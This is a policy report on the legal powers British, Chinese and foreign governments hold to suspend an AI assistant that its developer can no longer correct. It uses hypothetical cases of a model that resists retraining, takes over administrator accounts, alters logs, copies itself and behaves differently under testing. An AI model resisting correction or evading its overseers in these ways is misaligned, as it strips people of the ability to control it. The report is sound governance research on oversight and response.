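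Narayan was firmer with developers, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is sensible advice before a release, but the developer of the hypothetical assistant lost control after releasing it.

He could also point to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, often before their release. It has more than 100 technical specialists, which makes it much larger than the EU's model-evaluation unit, and it is better placed than most to recognise a system that its developer can't correct. But it has no legal powers of its own, and ministers had to negotiate with the companies and the US government to keep its access to the companies' latest models.

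The government tabled a clause on AI on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

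So the clause would let the government investigate foreign developers, but neither account describes a power to suspend a model. The clause would be useful in case A, because inspectors could make the developer show whether it can still change the system's behaviour. If it can't, ministers would have the evidence they need to use some other power. Penalties might also persuade a developer to withdraw the service.

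Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and so can't risk deterring foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures suggest that regulation has reduced access to new models, though only modestly so far. Her stronger objection is that ministers introduced such a wide power late, with little time for scrutiny.

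### Orders to drop a supplier

Other parts of the bill come closer to a power to suspend a service, but have had less attention. The original text lets a minister direct a regulated organisation to take or stop a particular action when its computer systems create a national security risk. In *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, Gowling WLG expected such orders to include temporary network isolation. Since the bill also regulates large data centres, a minister might use this power to make a British host isolate the machines running the assistant. That would be very close to what Sobel wanted, but without the drills or the report to Parliament within seven days.

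Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would extend that power to more organisations and add "vendor-related directions". These would let a minister order an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if it posed, or could pose, a risk to national security. The supplier could be based anywhere. The minister would normally have to consult both companies first, but could skip this, withhold the reasons and keep the order secret if national security required it.

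Britain has used a similar power before. In October 2022 it ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, though it gave them until the end of 2027 to do so. The equipment worked, and the government acted because of what Huawei might do or be made to do.

These directions have a much lower trigger than NC12. A minister need only consider that a risk to national security "could arise" and that the order is necessary and proportionate, without waiting for a system to be compromised or for anyone to predict a catastrophe. A power company's use of an assistant that its developer can't correct would plausibly meet this test. But the new directions would bind only the power company, so most of the assistant's British users would keep their access.

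Ministers rejected a power with a high threshold for use and a wide effect, while asking for powers with a low threshold and mostly narrower effects. They may reasonably prefer protecting the electricity grid to closing a popular service, but their choice leaves ordinary users dependent on the older emergency laws for protection.

None of this was law by mid-November. On 16 November, eight days before a major vote on the bill, a House of Lords committee called the government "complacent" about cyber threats and found that the bill fell short, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

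In case A, no British power clearly lets ministers order an American developer to switch off a harmless assistant, though the October clause could expose the problem and data-protection law might offer a faster route. In case B, ministers could use emergency regulations to order the British host to act if serious damage was imminent. They could perhaps also use section 132 or the bill's national security directions. If its trigger was met, NC12 would give them a clearer power over the host. In case C, the same powers could stop copies in known British data centres, but ministers would have to find copies on private machines before stopping them, and copies abroad would keep running.

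## What can the Chinese government do?

Chinese officials have broader legal powers to stop a working AI service than American or European officials do, and companies are less able to resist them. Regulators also know who runs many public AI services, because the companies must register them. The invented assistant runs in the United States, Ireland and the United Kingdom, where Chinese orders have no force. Suppose instead that a Chinese company offered the same assistant to 50 million people in China, on machines rented from Chinese hosts.

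| Binding power | Trigger | Addressee | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict network communications in a region (Cybersecurity Law, Article 60) | A need to protect national security and public order, or to handle a major public-security incident | Not stated; in practice, telecoms companies | The State Council, China's cabinet |
| Make a company remove a security risk (Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57 and 58) | A cybersecurity incident or, under Article 58, a fairly serious risk | Network operators, including hosts | For Article 58, departments at provincial level or above |
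| Ban the use of equipment or halt business (Emergency Response Law, Article 73) | A natural disaster, accident or public-health emergency | Companies and people in the affected area | The government leading the response, from county level up |
| Suspend a generative AI service (2023 measures, Article 21) | A breach that the company refuses to correct, or serious circumstances | The company providing the service | The regulator responsible, often the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |

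### Orders under the Cybersecurity Law

The power to restrict communications is the most drastic of these and probably the least useful against one AI service. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, allows "temporary measures" in "specified regions". Before the law existed, the government cut off most internet access in the Xinjiang region for about ten months after deadly riots in July 2009. A similar shutdown to stop the assistant would also disconnect hospitals, banks and everyone else in the region. The assistant's machines would keep running, and users elsewhere might not notice. The power could help more in case C, because cutting a region's links to the outside might stop copies from spreading while investigators looked for them.

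The law's most recent changes took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the 14-article amendment was the first since the law took effect in 2017. A new article on AI promises state support for research and stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but it doesn't create a power to switch off an AI system.

Articles 57 and 58 are more practical. Under the law, a network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services, and the definition of a network covers almost any system of connected computers. Hosts therefore have the same duties as developers. If officials find a fairly serious security risk, even without a break-in, they can summon the head of the company, and the company must fix the problem as they require. In case B, they could tell a host to isolate the machines because the system had taken over administrator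 accounts. In case A, they would have to argue that an assistant nobody can correct is a security risk to the network it runs on.

The law punishes forbidden content more harshly than poor security. Regulators can close a website or app if its operator refuses to stop transmitting prohibited information. The main penalty for failing to protect a network is a fine, which can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if critical infrastructure loses its primary functions.

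### Emergency orders

China passed its general law on emergencies in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious harm to society and requires an emergency response. Officials could argue that losing control of a system with 50 million users meets this definition before anyone gets hurt. The company might reply that nothing sudden has happened, since the assistant works as well as it did last week.

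*Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024, in Chinese) lets the government in charge of responding to an accident restrict or ban the use of equipment and facilities, and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. Other companies in the area must also obey its orders, so a company hosting the AI service would have to comply even if it had done nothing wrong. For public-security incidents, which include crime and terrorism, officials can also control the electricity supply in a particular area, which might let them cut power to a data centre where thieves were running stolen weights.

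The county government normally responds to an emergency first, which works better for a local disaster such as a flood than for a nationwide AI service. National departments take charge where other laws or regulations require it. If the ordinary emergency powers aren't enough, the State Council or the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, can declare a state of emergency under the constitution.

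### Registering and suspending AI services

The AI-specific rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chat assistant plainly could, must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with regulators. It must also explain its model and training data to inspectors and give them technical help.

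A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report it. The developer in case A can't retrain its model effectively, so it could break this rule the first time the assistant wrote something illegal. Chinese censorship rules are broad and can change quickly, so a Chinese regulator might want to suspend an uncorrectable assistant sooner than a Western regulator would, for political reasons as much as for safety.

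The power to suspend applies only where other laws don't already provide a penalty. Regulators can use it if a company refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are "serious". A developer that has tried to make corrections and failed hasn't refused, so regulators would have to rely on the second ground, and the measures don't define "serious". A company might also object that Chinese law normally lets ministries' own rules impose only warnings, criticism and limited fines. The regulators would probably answer that a temporary suspension is a corrective order, not a punishment.

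The measures bind the company that provides the service to the public, including through a programming interface. A host that only rents out machines isn't obviously covered, so the Cybersecurity Law is the better basis for an order in case B. The measures also don't apply to research and development that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover a model that escaped during a test. For services based abroad, the CAC can ask other bodies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking access.

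### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. The plan mentions AI security once, in a list of things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases, crop pests and the movement of people. It contains no procedure for shutting down an AI system.

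*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets the mention as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item in such a long list is weak evidence for that. The paper also cites stronger evidence, President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe and controllable.

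Other parts of the plan may matter more for a loss of control. The plan classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents, which makes it easier to use the emergency powers over equipment and businesses. It puts the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, the Party body that also operates as the CAC, in charge of coordinating the response. Once officials have warned that an accident is likely, they can suspend business before it happens, where the law permits. They are also supposed to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. An official who wanted to act early could cite these provisions, but would still have to work out which machines to stop and how.

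### Guidance on losing control

Later Chinese documents discuss AI emergencies in more detail, but they are mostly guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in September 2025 by a national standards committee and the country's cyber-emergency centre, lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles. Zhang and colleagues describe it as non-binding.

The same committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services that month. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), the guide was meant to help companies apply the 2023 measures and covers how to classify and respond to incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and that severity depends partly on how important the service is and how much business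 it has lost. The invented assistant would rate high on importance but zero on lost business. The guide urges companies to prepare, monitor their services and act quickly, but regulators would still need one of the binding laws to force a shutdown.

A national standard on generative AI, published in April 2025, is officially only a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues describe its tests and paperwork as steps that companies must complete before they offer a model to the public. It covers 31 risks, mainly concerning content, discrimination, unfair competition, personal rights and reliability. An earlier draft had also instructed developers to watch for models that might copy themselves. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

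### A proposal to prepare earlier

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang et al., first published in November 2025) assigns possible measures to the four phases of China's emergency system.

| Phase | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards that tighten as models gain dangerous abilities; shared tests for those abilities; information-sharing between companies; a direct channel from developers to officials |
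| Monitoring and early warning | Regular testing; checks for suspicious requests; hosts and officials watching for AI systems that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Fixing the fault; suspending or restricting access to the model, including inside the company; reporting to regulators or the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame; updated safety policies; regular exercises |

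The paper mainly proposes that every leading developer adopt a frontier safety policy, which states in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. According to the paper, China already requires assessments before release and reports of incidents, but these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and don't require tests for catastrophic risks. Three Chinese companies voluntarily agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none has done so. The paper recommends that regulators refuse to register a model until its developer has a safety policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous abilities.

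This would make good use of the registration system, since a regulator has the most influence over a company before its product has 50 million users. Officials could use the same approval to demand proof that the developer can correct the model and shut it down. But the paper says much less about what to do after a developer has lost control. It compares its aim to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. It suggests that hosts could cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs, but doesn't specify which official would order this.

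### Working services that regulators have restricted

Chinese regulators have suspended at least one working AI feature. In 2024 the cyberspace office of Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, made the AI writing website Kaishanhou turn off its text generator for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content. The office cited the 2023 measures. This is a useful precedent for case A, but the site was small and its operator could switch the feature off.

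A much larger suspension took place in June 2025, during China's university entrance exams. To prevent cheating, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies disabled a popular feature of their chat assistants, which answers questions from photographs. They switched it off nationwide for a few days and then restored it. The companies did not publish any government order, so it is unclear whether regulators required the suspension or the companies acted voluntarily.

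The clearest example of the government acting quickly is outside AI and involves Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. On 2 July 2021 the CAC began a security review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the app. The app didn't return to the stores until January 2023, but people who already had it could keep booking rides.

In March 2026 central regulators restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues report that officials worried about data security. The cyber-emergency centre also warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The restrictions targeted users, much like an American CISA directive, and copies elsewhere could keep running. An industry alliance with state backing issued non-binding advice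 to organisations to monitor the agent and shut down any abnormal behaviour.

### Fast orders and weak review

A Chinese regulator could probably suspend a registered assistant within a day. The American government acted just as quickly against Anthropic's models in June 2026, so the bigger difference is that Anthropic and one of its customers could both challenge the government in independent courts. A Chinese company can also sue a government agency, but the order normally stays in force during the case, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next model has another reason not to object.

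The Emergency Response Law has some safeguards. Measures must be proportionate, and officials must choose the option that does least damage to people's rights. Governments must file their emergency orders with the standing committee of the local people's congress and report to it afterwards. These committees are part of the same political system, so they offer much weaker protection than an independent court. The law also allows legal proceedings to pause if emergency measures make them impossible to continue.

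Outside scrutiny is limited as well. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) reported that the revised law could tighten restrictions on the media. This could make it harder to discover that officials had issued an unjustified order or failed to issue a necessary one. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, three weeks before the government locked down the city. The revised law punishes officials who delay or conceal reports, but engineers at an AI company might still hesitate to report that they had lost control of its main product.

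Broad powers also don't solve the technical problem of finding the model. Regulators can identify a service's provider from its registration, but in cases B and C they would need to know which machines were running the model. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their model weights, so other people may already be running copies when regulators issue an order.

In case A, Chinese regulators could almost certainly get the developer to suspend the assistant, by a formal order or a phone call, even if the legal grounds were weak. In case B, they could order Chinese hosts to isolate the machines under the Cybersecurity Law, or under the Emergency Response Law if they treated the loss of control as an accident. In case C, they could have copies in known Chinese data centres isolated in the same way, and could cut a region's communications. They would still have to find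 copies on private machines, and could do little about copies abroad except block access to them from China.

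## What can a government do about a service run from abroad?

Most countries host neither the invented assistant's developer nor its servers, which limits what their governments could do to stop the assistant. Under a basic rule of international law, a state may pass laws about conduct abroad, but it may not enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent.

The classic statement of the rule comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927. The year before, the French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship in international waters and sunk it, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled that Turkey could apply its law to the collision. But it added that a state may not exercise its power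 on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore there. If he had stayed in France, Turkey could still have charged him, but it could not have gone there to arrest him.

An American company might lose control of an AI service that runs in a Dublin data centre and has users in Brazil. Brazil could ban AI services that their developers can't correct, and a Brazilian court could fine the company for breaking the ban. Officials could also freeze the company's money in Brazilian banks and order Brazilian internet providers to block the service. But they couldn't send police into the data centre, so they would need Ireland's help to shut the service down there. If the model's weights were also stored in a fourth country, Brazil would need that country's help too.

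International law doesn't clearly settle whether officials violate another country's sovereignty when they use the internet to delete a program on a computer there. Many governments think they do, but Britain has argued that international law contains no such specific rule for cyber operations.

### How five governments restricted a foreign service

A government can still command the internet providers and app stores within its own borders, and several have done so against popular services.

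| Restriction | Legal ground | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in Brazil | Supreme Court order, after X disobeyed judges and closed its local office | 31 August 2024, within hours of the order | 8 October 2024, after X agreed to comply |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Data-protection law | 15 February 2025, weeks after the service launched there | 28 April 2025, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
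| Grok in Indonesia | A 2020 ministerial regulation on online platforms | 10 January 2026 | About 1 February 2026, on conditions |
| Grok in Malaysia | Communications law, including its ban on obscene content | 11 January 2026, eight days after the first notice | 23 January 2026, after X confirmed new safeguards |
| Telegram in India | Section 69A of the Information Technology Act | 16 June 2026, with one hour to comply | 22 June 2026, as planned |

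Brazil's block of X, Elon Musk's social network, shows how people may still be able to reach a blocked service. X had refused to suspend the accounts of people under criminal investigation. When it closed its Brazilian office, it also lost the local legal representative that the country's civil code requires (Meyer and Bustamante, 2024, *Musk's X Banned in Brazil*). Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the telecoms regulator to have X blocked within 24 hours, which meant instructing more than 20,000 internet providers, according to NewsX. He also threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The block affected 20 million users, according to Fortune (2024).

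On 18 September X began working again for some users in Brazil, despite the ban there. Associated Press' *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users* reported signs that X had begun sending its traffic through Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's internet addresses change constantly, and other services, including banks, share them. The internet providers' association told Reuters that blocking the addresses would cut off those services too, according to Macao News. X called its return "inadvertent and temporary", according to Silicon Republic's *X 'inadvertently' returns to Brazil after changing network providers*. The regulator restored the block within days, but only after Cloudflare helped to separate X's traffic from that of its other customers. A government would need similar help to block an AI assistant that used such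 a company.

South Korea did much less. DeepSeek paused new downloads while it worked with the data-protection regulator, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Its website stayed available, according to BusinessWorld, and people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator only advised them not to enter personal information. DeepSeek had told Italy weeks earlier that European law did not apply to it, but in South Korea it appointed local representatives and admitted shortcomings. The app returned to stores after DeepSeek accepted some of the regulator's recommendations.

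Indonesia and Malaysia set the closest precedents for the invented assistant, because they blocked the AI chatbot Grok through internet providers. They objected to its sexualised images, some of children, which also led Ofcom to investigate X. Malaysia's regulator demanded technical safeguards on 3 and 8 January, judged the replies inadequate and ordered providers to block Grok, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). The Philippines also blocked it for a few days. People could still reach Grok with a VPN or, on some connections, by changing a device's settings.

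*Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points out that all three governments presented their measures as conditional and corrective. Indonesia lifted its block after X committed in writing to concrete steps, but officials promised to keep checking (*Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). This approach depends on the company being able to change its model. The developer in case A couldn't keep such a commitment even if it signed one.

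### India's two powers

India can block an online service under section 69A of its Information Technology Act or suspend telecommunications altogether. The government can order blocking when it considers this "necessary or expedient" for national security, public order or a few other purposes. In an emergency, officials can block the service first and hear the company within 48 hours. Disobeying an order is punishable by a fine and up to seven years in prison.

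The government used the emergency procedure against Telegram, a messaging app which has more than 150 million users in India and is run by a Dubai company. Fraudsters were using it to sell what they said were leaked papers for a medical entrance exam. Authorities had already cancelled one sitting, and 2.2 million candidates were due to take the exam again on 21 June. Officials got Telegram to remove individual channels, but the sellers kept opening new ones. On 16 June the government ordered a complete block of the app until the day after the exam.

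Telegram sued, arguing that the law covers specific "information" and not a whole platform. Justice Tejas Karia (2026) rejected the challenge in *Telegram FZ LLC & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors*, three days after the blocking order. He reasoned that the law also covers an app because its definition of information includes "computer programmes" and "software". He found the block proportionate because narrower measures had failed and it would last less than a week. The same reading would cover an AI assistant, which is also software.

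Sinha (2026), in *India's Telegram Ban Risks Normalizing Platform-Wide Blocking*, objects that the judge accepted with little scrutiny the government's claims that narrower measures had failed. Sinha also notes that students immediately switched to VPNs and other apps. That shows people could get around the block, but it doesn't show how many fraudsters kept their customers.

The order also required Telegram to stop users from editing old messages until 30 June, because fraudsters had been altering them to fake evidence of leaks. Indian internet providers could carry out the block without Telegram's help, but only Telegram could switch off editing, so a similar order would achieve nothing in case B.

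Blocking can also accidentally disrupt a service in other countries. One Indian carrier, Rcom, falsely announced itself as the route to Telegram's addresses to discard the traffic. The announcement spread abroad and cut off some users there, according to *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026). A Pakistani carrier had done much the same to YouTube in 2008. In the Indian case, most international carriers rejected the false route, so even a government willing to break the rules couldn't rely on this method to stop a service worldwide.

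A 2023 Indian law also lets the national and state governments suspend telecommunications services during a public emergency or for public safety. Under the Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024), a senior official must publish the order with reasons, define the area it covers and limit the suspension to 15 days. A committee must review the order within five days. These orders are public, whereas the government told Telegram to keep its blocking order confidential. A suspension could stop a whole district from reaching the assistant, but only by also cutting off the district's other online services.

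### When is blocking enough?

Blocking works best when a service endangers its own users. If the assistant started recommending dangerous drug doses, a block would protect most people in the country within a day or two. Some would get around it with a VPN, but that takes effort, and many of them would have heard why the government had acted.

A long block is harder to sustain. Russia has been restricting Telegram since August 2025, but the service still had more than 94 million Russian users in the first quarter of 2026, only about 1.5% fewer than in the previous quarter. In early April, the success rate for reaching Telegram without a VPN fell to 5%, according to OSW, a Polish research centre. The user figures are too early to show the full effect of that drop, but at least 40% of Russians now use VPNs.

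A block on a system that nobody can correct might have to last a long time. India's block had a fixed end date, and in the other four cases the company could offer changes. A government that blocked the assistant would have to wait until the developer regained control or someone switched the service off.

Some local users might depend on the assistant without knowing it. A Brazilian hospital might book appointments through American software that sends questions to the assistant from a server in Virginia. Brazilian internet providers would see only the hospital's connection to the software company, so they wouldn't know to block it.

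Blocking is least useful when the system acts on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need anyone there to use them. A country that blocked the assistant's website would stop its residents from contacting it, but the assistant could still attack computers in that country from addresses that nobody had blocked. Defenders could block those addresses as they found them, but only someone with access to the machines running the assistant could stop the attacks at their source.

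### Getting help from the country with the machines

The fastest route is usually to call the host, which can disconnect a customer within hours if it is willing. If it refuses, the government can ask the host's own government to act, but a request doesn't give that government new powers. Britain rejected a shutdown power, saying it couldn't simply turn AI off, but another country that wanted servers in Britain stopped would need Britain to have that power.

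Police forces can also ask each other for help, as those in eight countries did against the Emotet botnet. The main treaty for such requests is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which has about 80 members, including the United States, Britain and Brazil. China, Russia and India have not joined. Ireland signed in 2002 but had not ratified it by early 2025, so requests about the Irish servers might have to rely on other agreements.

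Each member of the treaty keeps a contact point open day and night. Investigators can use it to quickly ask another country to preserve data for at least 60 days, but this secures evidence and leaves the machines running. A formal request can go further, because members must give their police the power to seize data or make it inaccessible. The treaty's official commentary mentions computer viruses as a possible target. British police could therefore, in principle, seize a copy of the model's weights or make it inaccessible at Brazil's request.

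Such a request would need a criminal investigation, and many countries help only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. A case in which an assistant merely ignores its engineers would probably not qualify. Formal requests are also slow. In 2014 the committee that oversees the convention found that replies normally took six to 24 months. A review panel appointed by President Obama had found that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A later protocol provides faster help, but only when someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk.

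### Pressure on companies with something to lose

A government can often get quicker results from a company that has money or staff in the country. De Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover X's fines. Carvalho (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* that Starlink at first told the regulator it would not block X, then gave in within days. The judge later took 18.35 million reais (roughly $3 million) from the two companies' accounts, and Congresso em Foco reported that about 11 million of it came from Starlink.

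Large cloud companies have data centres and customers in many countries, so Brazil could put similar pressure on a host that ran the assistant in Dublin. The method may be unfair, since Starlink was a separate company and the host might have done nothing wrong. A smaller host with no business in Brazil could ignore the threat.

Courts in different countries may also disagree. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, although Google was not accused of wrongdoing. Later that year a federal judge in California ruled, at Google's request, that the order could not be enforced in the United States. A host could face the same conflict if Brazil told it to switch off servers that another country's law allowed it to run, or that its own government had ordered it to keep on.

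### Must a state stop machines that harm others?

States have a general duty not to knowingly let anyone use their territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

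A government that knew an uncontrolled AI system was attacking foreign hospitals from one of its data centres would be in a similar position. But states disagree about how far this duty binds them online, and a 2015 UN expert group endorsed it only as a voluntary norm. Even on a strict view, the duty applies only if the state knows about the machines and the harm is serious. A country could host the invented assistant without breaching the duty, since the assistant has hurt nobody.

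The same judgment limits what a victim may do. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that disabled a copy of the assistant on a foreign server would face a similar objection, even if the other country had ignored its requests. It could plead necessity, which international law accepts as an excuse when a state has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That plea might justify disabling an assistant that was attacking a power grid, but not a popular one that had so far behaved well.

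### Weights that anyone can download

Case C is hardest when the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did. A government can ask websites to remove the files, but it can't recall copies that people have already saved.

Whoever runs a copy of the model can usually switch it off, so the legal problem is finding thousands of operators. Some will be in countries that refuse to help. Even if the copies were in only ten countries, all cooperative, investigators would have to prepare ten sets of requests, and formal answers might take months or years. In the meantime, an operator could move the model to another country by copying a file.

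Copies of a very large model would mostly run in data centres, so governments could start with the biggest ones and put pressure on the companies that own or supply them. This could greatly reduce the number of copies but would not amount to a suspension. Ordinary law could do almost nothing about an overseas data centre whose owner has no business elsewhere and whose government wants the model to keep running.

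### Could an international body order a suspension?

The UN Security Council comes closest to having the power to order a worldwide suspension. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can require every UN member to take measures short of force, which under the UN Charter include interrupting "means of communication". It could tell states to make hosting companies in their territory disconnect an AI system. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, and most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The Council has never ordered the suspension of an AI service.

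No other body has comparable authority. The International Telecommunication Union's constitution lets each country suspend international telecommunications, provided it notifies the others through the union, but the union can't order a suspension. A new UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, will take effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. Like the Budapest Convention, it concerns crimes and evidence. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, members are to consider national bans on some uses, but each country decides whether to impose them.

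The UN also set up a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025, and national AI safety institutes share testing methods through a network. These could help governments agree that a system was out of control, but neither the UN initiatives nor the network can order anyone to stop it. In 2026 a coordinated suspension would therefore depend on governments contacting each other directly, and on each having a domestic legal power that applied to the case.

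In case A, a foreign government could block the assistant and press the developer, through its local money or business, to switch the service off. In case B, a block would protect many local users, but stopping the system would require the hosts or the governments of the United States, Ireland and the United Kingdom to act. In case C, a government could stop copies on its own territory and ask others to do the same, but no international body could readily make an unwilling country cooperate.

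## What proof would an order need, and how is the harm to users weighed?

A government with the legal power to act would still have to justify using it. That would be difficult for the invented assistant, because none of its 50 million users has noticed a fault. The evidence would have to come from people who can see more than the users can, and officials would have to weigh it against the harm of taking the assistant away.

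### Who could show that control is gone?

The developer would have the best evidence, because its engineers would have records of every attempt to retrain the model or change its instructions, and of how the model behaved afterwards. But a company that wants to keep its service online has a reason to attribute any failed attempts to ordinary bugs.

Outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could check this with a fairly simple experiment. They could ask the engineers to make several harmless changes to a private copy, such as making it decline questions about chess, and then make the same changes to an older model. If the older model changed and the newer one didn't, poor engineering would be an unlikely explanation. The test could still miss a problem, because Somani and colleagues warn that models may operate differently in testing environments, and a model might accept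 a change about chess but resist the ones that matter.

The host would probably know little about what the assistant writes, but it could show who had logged in, which outside machines the system had contacted, and whether servers had restarted after someone shut them down. In case B, these records might be more reliable than the developer's, because a system with administrator access could have altered the developer's logs.

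Business customers see what the assistant does in their offices and the developer knows how it works, but neither has both kinds of information. Confidentiality clauses usually stop them from sharing what they know, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. The summary adds that AI incidents have come to light mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits.

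In case A, an engineer may be the only person willing to tell the authorities. The same summary recommends that legislators void non-disclosure agreements that stop staff from reporting hazards, and some American states already protect employees who report them. One engineer may misunderstand the problem or have a grudge, so a tip would normally justify an inspection, not a shutdown. Copies of internal messages about failed corrections would be much harder for the company to explain away.

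### How sure must officials be?

Few of the relevant powers require proof beyond reasonable doubt, or even proof that danger is more likely than not. Several British powers require "reasonable grounds", meaning facts that would lead a sensible person to the minister's conclusion. In *Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a minister doesn't have to prove a future danger to national security as if it were a past event.

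American courts usually check whether an agency acted arbitrarily, or whether "substantial evidence" supports its findings. Substantial evidence only has to be enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding, even if other evidence contradicts it. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't name a standard, so judges would probably check whether an order was arbitrary.

When experts disagree, American judges generally let an agency rely on its own experts if their view is reasonable. The Supreme Court said so in a 1989 dispute over an Oregon dam. EU judges have required a fuller explanation. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that officials could act before anyone had proved harm, but not on a purely hypothetical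 risk. It also held that they could reject the committee's advice only for reasons of equal scientific quality.

Judges are even more deferential when a government cites national security. In April 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, saying "we do not lightly override the Department's judgment" in such matters, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the parallel case in San Francisco, compared officials' statements with their conduct. They had called Anthropic a potential saboteur while negotiating a contract with it, and later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work. A government that declared the assistant uncontrollable while its own departments kept using it would show the same inconsistency.

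Under any of these standards, a failed correction test would probably be enough to show that the developer had lost control. But many of the powers also require officials to show that the assistant is about to hurt someone. They would need separate evidence for that, such as tests in which the assistant gave dangerous advice or tried to break into other systems.

### What users lose when a chatbot disappears

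Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is the most closely studied suspension. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records of more than 8,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the change in Italian users' output after the ban with the change in Austria and France over the same days. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing software fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

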